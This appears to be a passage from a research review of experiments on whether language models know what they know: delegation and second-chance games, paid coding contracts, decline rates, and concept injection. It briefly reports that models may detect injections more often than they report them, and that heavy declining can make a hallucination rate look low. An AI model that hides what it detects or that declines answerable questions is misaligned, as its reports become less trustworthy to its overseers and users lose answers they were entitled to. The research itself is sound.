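The model then sees 50 questions, its own answers to them, and whether the teammate got each one right. The teammate is simulated, so Ackerman could set its accuracy. Finally, the model gets new questions from the same set and answers or delegates each one, aiming to get the team as many correct answers as possible. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should delegate the questions on which its own chance of being right is below 40%.

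Ackerman measured how difficult each question was for the model itself in two ways. One was whether the model had got the question wrong on the baseline test. The other, for models whose token probabilities were available, was the *entropy* of the model's answer probabilities on that test. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one option and highest when the options are equally likely, so it is the reverse of the consistency that Yax and colleagues measured.

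The main result is the partial correlation between own difficulty and the decision to delegate, controlling for signs of public difficulty. These signs include the question's topic, its length, the share of characters that are not letters and, for the science questions, a human rating of difficulty. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly. The model chose from ranges such as 20–40%, and Ackerman averaged the midpoints of these ranges, weighting each by the probability the model gave that range. If the model gave 0.6 to 20–40% and 0.4 to 40–60%, the estimate would be 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38%.

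Ackerman also asked these models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. In most comparisons, their delegation decisions followed entropy more closely than their stated confidence did, and followed the signs of public difficulty less closely. This supports using choices instead of reports. Including a teammate also seems to help. In a simpler game without one, models could pass or answer, gaining a point if they were right and losing one if they were wrong. Their choices in that game depended more on how hard they thought the question was for people.

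### How well the models delegated

Many models delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, even after the controls. But the largest partial correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the remaining variation in the decisions. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. The effect did not differ significantly between science and factual questions, or between multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People usually seem to know at once whether they know a fact, but these models showed no such advantage on factual questions.

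Newer models generally did better, though models of similar ability differed. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the project, found that GPT-4.1 was weaker than the older GPT-4o, and that Claude models did better than their general ability would suggest while Gemini models did worse. Post-training may explain some of these differences.

A correlation can be low because a model's confidence is a poor guide to the right answer, even if the model has good access to that confidence. The probability of a model's top answer on the baseline test separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75, so even a model with perfect access to this probability would often delegate the wrong questions. Entropy avoids this problem because it measures the model's uncertainty whether or not the answer is right. Most of the models with available probabilities delegated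 more when their entropy had been high, and the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5.

The models can't access their token probabilities while deciding, because the network computes them only at the end. Ackerman suggests that they use a related signal from earlier in the network. This signal seems to depend on context. When models chose to answer a question in the game, their answer differed from their baseline test answer nearly 30% of the time.

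Some models also had strong habits that hid whatever they knew. OpenAI's models were reluctant to delegate, and some models hesitated even when the teammate had answered all 50 practice questions correctly. Others relied on misleading cues. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those.

A team that benefited from good delegation would score higher than either member alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Most of the other models' teams scored substantially lower than their better member would have alone.

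### Other explanations for the choices

A mechanical explanation is that the possible answers compete with the option to delegate. Suppose the network gives the token for delegating a score of 3. If it gives answer A a score of 5 and the other three answers a score of 1, the software will pick A. If it gives all four answers a score of 2, the software will pick delegation, even though nothing in the network has assessed whether the question is uncertain. Ackerman tested this by having selected models first write only whether they would answer or delegate. Models that chose to answer then saw the question again. The effect was smaller but generally remained. The models could still have worked out possible answers internally before deciding. A decision based on how closely those answers competed would be functional but not algorithmic metacognition.

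Ackerman also considers whether developers trained some models to know which kinds of questions they are good at. The evidence against this is that models from several developers succeeded, and that they did equally well on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have prepared them for.

These replies don't deal with questions that are hard for language models in general. Ackerman controls for the question's wording and its difficulty for people, but *Beyond Confidence* found that such controls leave much of the public difficulty uncontrolled. If a model's delegations and its errors each correlated at 0.5 with difficulty for language models after the controls, this alone would produce a partial correlation between the two of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, close to the highest Ackerman found. Entropy has the same problem, since an obscure question probably spreads out most models' probabilities.

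All the models answered the same questions in the baseline tests, so researchers could control for difficulty better by adding to the analysis the share of other models that got each question wrong. If a model's own errors still predicted which questions it delegated, that would be much stronger evidence of self-knowledge. So far, the game shows that models use information about difficulty in their choices, as test 3 requires, but not that they pass test 2.

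### The Second Chance Game

The Delegate Game tests whether a model knows that it knows an answer, and Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether it can anticipate which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the baseline test and a message, which may be false, that its previous answer was wrong. It must then choose a different answer without seeing the previous one. To do so reliably, it must work out what it would have said.

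Any new wording can change some answers by chance. Ackerman therefore also ran a neutral version, in which the message said that the response had been lost in transmission. If $c$ is the share of answers that changed, the score is

$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 52% in the game would score 0.4. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

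A model could raise its score without anticipating its answer by choosing at random, choosing implausible options or adding noise to its decision. Ackerman looked for signs of each. A model choosing at random would be right no more often than chance on questions it had first answered wrong. A model choosing implausible options would avoid its original second choice. Noise would raise the entropy of the answer probabilities. The table shows the results of the last two checks for four models from *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*. A model that changes its answer has three other options, so it would pick its original second choice 33% of the time by chance.

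| Model | Changed to its second choice: science | Facts | Change in entropy: science | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 71% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 73% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 61% | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Grok 3 | 71% | 61% | +0.10 | +0.18 |

The rise in entropy for Gemini and Grok is consistent with added noise, though it doesn't rule out self-prediction. In the later, larger analysis, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both question sets. Some models that delegated well did poorly here, so Ackerman treats anticipating an answer and judging one's confidence as separate skills.

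Models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain on the baseline test. Self-prediction should produce the opposite, because a model can most easily predict, and so avoid, an answer it is certain of. Choosing at random among the four options would have changed the answer 75% of the time, more often than any model did. Perhaps the message only makes the first answer slightly less likely, which is enough to change it when another option is almost as likely.

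Another explanation is that the models treated the message as a hint about the question. If somebody tells you that an answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, that answer was probably the most tempting option, whoever chose it. A model that reasoned this way would switch to the next most plausible option and pass all three checks. Researchers could test this by telling the model that another model's answer was wrong. If it avoided its own first choice just as often, the game would not be evidence of self-prediction. Even successful self-prediction might only mean that the model had answered the question internally and then avoided that answer, which Singh and colleagues do not count as second-order processing.

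### Accepting and declining paid tasks

A model loses nothing by delegating to a good teammate, but Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied choices in which failure is penalised. They first asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most gave higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at distinguishing these tasks from the ones they would fail, although more capable Claude models were.

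The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its code worked and losing $1 if it failed. It could see its earlier contracts, decisions and results. The researchers switched reasoning off so that models couldn't solve the task before deciding.

Half the contracts were for tasks the model could do. If it accepts a share $a_1$ of these and a share $a_0$ of the tasks it can't do, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

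$$\tfrac{1}{2}a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_0$$

Accepting everything or declining everything earns nothing on average, and perfect choices earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although it did not get better at telling which tasks it could do. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

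Profits can rise this way because a model's choices depend on how confident it must be to accept a contract, as well as on what it knows about its abilities. Suppose a model's internal confidence follows a bell curve for the tasks it can do and another for the tasks it can't, with means one standard deviation apart. With a low threshold, it might accept 98% of the first group and 84% of the second, earning 7 cents per contract. With a threshold halfway between the means, it would accept 69% and 31% and earn 19 cents. The higher threshold would make the model more cautious without making it any better at telling which tasks it can do.

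Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions fitted their stated chances of success. A model that maximises expected profit should accept when its chance $p$ is above 50%, since the expected profit is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. The models followed fairly consistent thresholds and were averse to risk. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational but rested on estimates that were too high. However, each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, in the same line. It could have based the decision on the number it had just written, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that an internal sense of confidence guided both.

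The choice of tasks also prevents the experiment from meeting test 2. To give every model a 50% chance of success, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore have made perfect choices by judging only which tasks are hard for language models in general.

A third experiment tested whether models notice trouble while working on a long task. Ten models tried to fix problems in real software and estimated their chance of success after every action. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they failed, which made their estimates more informative. The estimates then became less informative as confidence in the failing attempts caught up. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating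 successes from failures after finishing than after their first action. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that reasoning models almost never declined problems beyond their ability, even when the prompt encouraged them to admit ignorance. The paper concludes that models have no built-in mechanism for recognising their limits. The result doesn't establish that, because a model with accurate information about its chances would also attempt everything if its threshold for declining were high enough.

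### How often released models decline to answer

The same problem affects comparisons of models that people use now. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models difficult factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines as the proportion of wrong guesses when the model doesn't know the answer. In simplified form, with $W$ for wrong answers and $D$ for questions declined, it is

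$$\frac{W}{W + D}$$

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, at its highest effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% in Artificial Analysis' comparison. This gap alone may not show that Argon is far better at knowing what it doesn't know.

But two models with the same knowledge and self-knowledge could produce these rates. For example, a model might get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer them all. Its confidence again follows two bell curves, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. The table shows the effect of changing only the threshold for answering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

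| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 578 | 247 | 175 | 59% | 33 |
| Middle | 505 | 123 | 372 | 25% | 38 |
| High | 300 | 27 | 673 | 4% | 27 |

With the high threshold, the model declines half the questions it would have got right. This lowers its hallucination rate, because these questions count as declined. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

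Very small models show that this can happen in practice. A model with 1.7 billion parameters has a rate of 8% on the same list as Argon, and a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the list from Artificial Analysis. These models probably decline a large share of the questions, rather than understanding their limits better than GPT-6.2 Astra does.

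Developers have a reason to set the threshold low. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that tests that reward correct answers and don't penalise wrong ones encourage models to attempt every question. On one such measure, factual accuracy, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second among the models tested. Instructions can also move the threshold, as they did when Servajean and Servajean warned models that one answer was risky.

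The threshold may not explain the whole gap between Astra and Argon. Google's later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also had a 4% rate at medium effort. At high effort, it had the best overall AA-Omniscience score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A model that declined nearly everything would score close to zero, so Carbon must answer many questions correctly. But a high score could come from knowing more facts, better separating known facts from unknown ones, or a well-chosen threshold.

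To find out which, researchers could make each model answer every question and record when it would decline under several different penalties for a wrong answer. For each model, they could then plot the share of its right answers that it would keep, rather than decline to give, against the share of its wrong answers that it would keep. Changing a model's threshold for answering moves it along its own curve. If Argon kept more of its right answers than Astra at every share of wrong answers kept, it would be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers would still have to check whether Argon's choices predicted Astra's errors as well as Argon's own.

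## Whether reports depend on internal states

A model that gives a question a high difficulty rating, or hands it to a teammate, may be responding only to the question's wording. Researchers can rule this out with test 4, which changes the model's activations but not the text. Some studies use a weaker version that measures an internal state without changing it and checks whether the model can report the measurement.

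In most of these experiments, models predict their own behaviour, classify their own activations or report whether somebody has tampered with them, rather than judge difficulty. The results still bear on test 4 because they show whether a model's internal states can affect its reports. They also bear on test 5 because researchers can trace which parts of the network produce a report and check whether those parts are separate from the ones that do the task.

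### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own answers, and a second model to predict the same properties of the first model's answers from the same data. The first model predicted them better. Singh and colleagues accept this as evidence of privileged access, but the first model may have worked out its answer internally and then identified the property from that answer.

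In 2025, Song and colleagues tested what models know about language and found that they had no advantage in predicting their own answers over those of similar models. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% of its own answers, 68% of a close relative's and 60% of an unrelated model's. A researcher who compared the model only with the unrelated one would greatly overestimate its self-knowledge. Song and colleagues later proposed a stricter standard for privileged access. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) still thinks that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to the concepts each model has learned, not to awareness of its own processing.

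Singh and colleagues single out a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between two refrigerators that differed in five ways. Each person was assigned five random weights that determined how much each feature mattered. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their own choices. For versions without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense alone did not reveal the weights.

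Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for new kinds of choice. It also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into them. But training on the choices could have stored a fact such as "this person cares about price", which the models later recalled. That would be stored self-knowledge, like a model's knowledge that it is weak at geometry, rather than monitoring.

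### Predicting labels taken from activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) asked models to report on their activations more directly, using a method they compare to biofeedback. They gave a model sentences describing actions, some unethical, and trained a probe on its activations to detect the unethical ones. They sorted the sentences into two groups by the probe's output, showed the model examples labelled by group, and asked it to label new ones. The model did considerably better than chance.

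However, a sentence's label depended largely on whether it described something unethical, and the model could learn that from the text. So Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe's output was still a real property of the activations, but it no longer had an obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

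In another version, Ji-An and colleagues took the labels from the directions along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes to predict these labels from the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed the text. The probes did at least as well as the model.

The controls show that the original results don't require access to internal states, but models may still have such access. Learning to report an arbitrary direction from a few dozen examples would be hard even for a system that could inspect its own activations well.

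Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a more meaningful property. They gave models questions with a false hint, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly the true and false answers were present while the model reasoned. To do this, they copied each activation $\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell}$, from token $i$ and layer $\ell$, into a separate run of the model and checked whether the model then named the answer $b$. If it did, $\psi$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The *belief dominance* of an answer is the average over all $T$ tokens and $L$ layers:

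$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{T L} \sum_{i} \sum_{\ell} \psi(\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell}, b)$$

With 100 tokens and 80 layers, there are 8,000 activations. If 2,400 of them lead the model to name Paris, the belief dominance of Paris is 0.3.

The researchers sorted these scores into three groups and asked the models to predict the group from labelled examples. Singh and colleagues then trained probes on only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and the false answer, without the question or the false claim. The table shows accuracies, and random guessing would give 33%.

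| Predicting the dominance of | Llama 3 70B itself | Probe on two names | Gemma 3 27B itself | Probe on two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| The false answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The models beat random guessing, but so did a probe that had no information about whether there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes pick up simple properties such as how common a name is. The same problem arises with difficulty, much of which Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted from word counts. A model that could report the output of its own difficulty probe might therefore be relying only on the question's wording.

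### Concept injection

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the activations. To obtain a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding the vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer gives

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The wording was the same with and without an injection.

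At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Random vectors produced reports on only 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength.

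In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word, but injecting the vector afterwards had no such effect. This test is closer to ordinary monitoring because the model was judging its own output. However, the injection may have changed how the model read the preceding sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural reply.

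### A general shift towards "yes"

Adding a vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and found no rise in "yes" answers. *Introspection or Entropy?*, a set of experiments on 14 open-weight models, argues that this check is too weak. A model chooses between "yes" and "no" according to the difference between their scores, $d$:

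$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose an injection raises $d$ by 3 on every question. If $d$ starts at −8 for "Is the Earth flat?", the chance of a "yes" rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, which nobody would notice in a small experiment. If $d$ starts at −2 for "Do you detect an injected thought?", the chance rises from 12% to 73%.

*Introspection or entropy* therefore compares how much injection changes $d$ for the detection question and for factual questions. Averaged over the models, the change was no larger for the detection question, although in some models it was much larger and in others much smaller. Injection also tended to pull $d$ towards zero, whether it started positive or negative, which suggests that injection mainly made the models less certain of their usual answer. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also finds that a general shift towards "yes" confounds the test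 in Llama 3.1 8B, but says that larger models may not have this problem.

*Introspection or Entropy?* kept the injection active while the models answered. *Latent Introspection* (2026), whose researchers pointed out this difference in a reply, injected a concept only into an earlier part of the conversation and switched the injection off before the question. The model could then detect the injection only from its lasting effects on the activations stored for the earlier text. With Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work. The researchers also report that the model could identify the concept, which a general shift towards "yes" would not explain.

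### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open-weight models. At the best layers, Qwen3 235B reported an injection on 54% of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B on 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

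Other results also suggest that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate processes. When the researchers switched off the vector before Qwen replied, Qwen detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. Its correct guesses also came later in the reply than its wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but mostly can't tell what it was.

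The controls support a limited version of this claim. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so its answers there show no special knowledge of itself. At other layers, it reported injections in itself more often. Even at those layers, under one setting, it claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from a strange prompt. In a condition they call "gaslight", they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama scored near chance and mostly answered that its activations had been changed,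 while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish changed activations from a manipulated prompt.

The models therefore seem to detect irregularity in general. But a system can monitor its state without knowing what caused it, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A person can notice that they feel anxious without knowing whether coffee or an approaching deadline is responsible. Not knowing the cause matters less for judgements of difficulty than for claims about detecting injections. If a confusing prompt and an injected vector both made a model unsure of its answer, it should report low confidence in both cases. However, the control shows that a reported "injected thought" is poor evidence that a model can recognise that its activations have been changed.

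Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters did not detect interventions. Over more than 11,000 pairs of trials with and without an intervention, their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on the activations of two models identified interventions with 96% and 75% accuracy, so the information was present. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to report interventions did so almost perfectly. These results need not conflict with studies that found detection, because those studies used much larger models and Ferrara also used interventions other than adding concept vectors.

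The original Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower after an intervention. This confidence distinguished trials with an intervention from those without one with an AUROC of 0.647. A numerical rating can evidently carry information that a yes-or-no answer leaves out, and this may also be true of Moran and Whiting's forecasts. But the intervention could have changed the number directly, without the model detecting that anything was wrong, which Ferrara calls first-order leakage.

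### The mechanism behind a report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. They broke its layers' activity into *features*, patterns that tend to respond to particular kinds of content. Some later-layer features, which they call gates, push the model towards its default answer of "no". A very large number of earlier-layer features, which they call evidence carriers, each respond weakly to some kinds of injection and suppress the gates. When an injection activates enough evidence carriers, the gates weaken and the model can answer "yes".

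To test this account, the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they made the model begin its reply by claiming to have detected a concept, its success at naming the concept fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Copying the gates' activity from injected runs into normal runs produced false detections on up to 25% of trials.

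Gemma's ability to detect injections seems to come from training after the first stage. After the first stage alone, when the network had only learned to predict text, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Nobody had trained either model to detect injections. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Some models may therefore detect more than they normally report.

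This is the closest any of these studies comes to the separate process that test 5 requires. The circuit also has one of the properties that Singh and colleagues look for, since it responds to many different disturbances and not just to one feature of the activations, such as their size. But the researchers separated detecting a concept from naming it. They did not separate judging a task from doing it, or show that the model uses the gates to assess its ordinary work, and they note that the mechanism may not extend beyond this artificial setting. The direction that best separated detected concepts from undetected ones was associated with words such as "facts" at one end and "confused" at the other, which hints at a link with confidence.

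### The case for functional access

Lindsey claims only "functional introspective awareness", and stresses that it is unreliable and may depend on shallow, specialised mechanisms. Under Lindsey's definition, a report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes, through an internal route and not through the model's earlier words. The model must also represent the state as its own, but Lindsey says the experiments offer only indirect evidence of this. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* quotes an even less demanding definition by Comsa and Shanahan, under which an accurate report is introspective if a causal process links it to the state. Someone who accepts that definition can grant most of the criticisms above and still say that some models introspect.

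Even this weaker claim requires that the internal state cause the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, warn that an intervention can produce an accurate report without acting through the state it describes. For example, training a model to take risks might separately teach it to say that it takes risks. They originally thought Lindsey's experiment avoided this problem, since a vector for "bread" is unrelated to the idea of being injected.

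A commenter argued that a model might report an injected thought without having detected it. If the injected concept is bread, the model could say "yes, I detect a thought" because that answer lets it mention bread. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues also found that their models still detected injections when the prompt penalised naming any concept. These results make the commenter's explanation less likely.

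The larger models therefore have some functional access to disturbances in their activations, at least under favourable conditions. That makes it more plausible that they could report how difficult they find a task, but the two abilities may have little in common, since detecting that "bread" doesn't belong in a conversation is a different task from estimating the chance of solving an equation.

### Steering stated confidence

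Experiments on confidence are more relevant. Kumaran and colleagues put a question and the model's earlier answer into the prompt, so the answer could not change, and steered the activations at different tokens. Steering just before the answer or at its first token did not affect the confidence the model then stated, but steering at its last token did. The request for a rating came after that token, which supports their view that the model had already evaluated the answer. The result is also some evidence of the separability that test 5 requires.

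*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering along a confidence direction often moved stated confidence by more than 2 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Steering along a different direction, associated with commitment, moved it by less than 1 point on average, so the effect is at least partly specific to the direction. *Don't Ask* (2026) used a similar method with ratings of emotional states. It replayed the same conversations while steering the activations, and the ratings changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and emotion.

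These results partly meet test 4, but a direction that moves confidence ratings need not represent the model's chance of success. If researchers find the direction by comparing replies that state high and low confidence, it may represent only sounding confident. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) removes one confound by comparing only replies to the same question, which keeps difficulty and topic constant. But its directions still come from the confidence the model expressed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) builds one of its directions from a measure based on the probability of the answer, using only correct answers. This direction is a better starting point for testing whether ratings follow uncertainty.

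In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), researchers inserted confidence figures such as 10% or 95% into a model's reasoning at the point where it had made a mistake. This can show whether a model responds to stated doubt, but not whether its reports depend on internal states, because an outside reader would see the same figures.

### A causal test of difficulty ratings

Methods exist for changing a model's uncertainty about a problem without changing the text, but no published study appears to have used them to test whether the model's difficulty rating also changes.

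Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to Canberra and 25% to Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. Researchers could inject a weak "Sydney" vector while the model reads the question, changing the probabilities to 55% and 40%. Canberra would still be the most likely answer, but the chance of an error would rise from 30% to 45%. The researchers would then switch off the vector, check that the change in the model's uncertainty persists, and ask the model how hard it finds the question. A "Sydney" vector is better than an "uncertainty" vector, which might directly make the model talk about difficulty.

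A higher difficulty rating would not be enough, because any disturbance to the network might raise it. Researchers should also inject the concept "Canberra", which should make the model more certain, and an irrelevant concept such as "bread", at a strength that disrupts the network about as much.

| Injected concept | Uncertainty about the answer | Rating, if it follows uncertainty | Rating, if any disturbance raises it |
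|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Canberra | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Bread | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Rises |

The vector might also make the model more likely to write high numbers. To measure this, researchers could ask for a rating of difficulty on some runs and a rating of easiness on others. If $e$ is the real change in judged difficulty and $b$ is the bias towards high numbers, the two ratings change by

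$$\Delta_{\text{hard}} = e + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{\text{easy}} = -e + b$$

so $e = (\Delta_{\text{hard}} - \Delta_{\text{easy}})/2$. If the difficulty rating rose by 2.0 points and the easiness rating fell by 1.4, the real change would be 1.7 points and the bias 0.3.

Injecting Sydney might still raise the model's difficulty rating by activating its knowledge that people often confuse the two cities. Researchers should therefore also ask the model how hard the question is for most people. If the model monitors its own uncertainty, the injection should change its rating of difficulty for itself more than its rating for others. Researchers would need many questions, including some that the model already rates as hard, in case injections pull every rating towards the middle of the scale.

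If the model's ratings followed its chance of error across these conditions, they would pass test 4. A single first-order signal could be enough for this, since the competition between Canberra and Sydney might feed straight into the rating. For test 5, researchers would have to find a part of the network that links this competition to the rating. Disabling that part should stop the rating from following the model's uncertainty without changing the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney.
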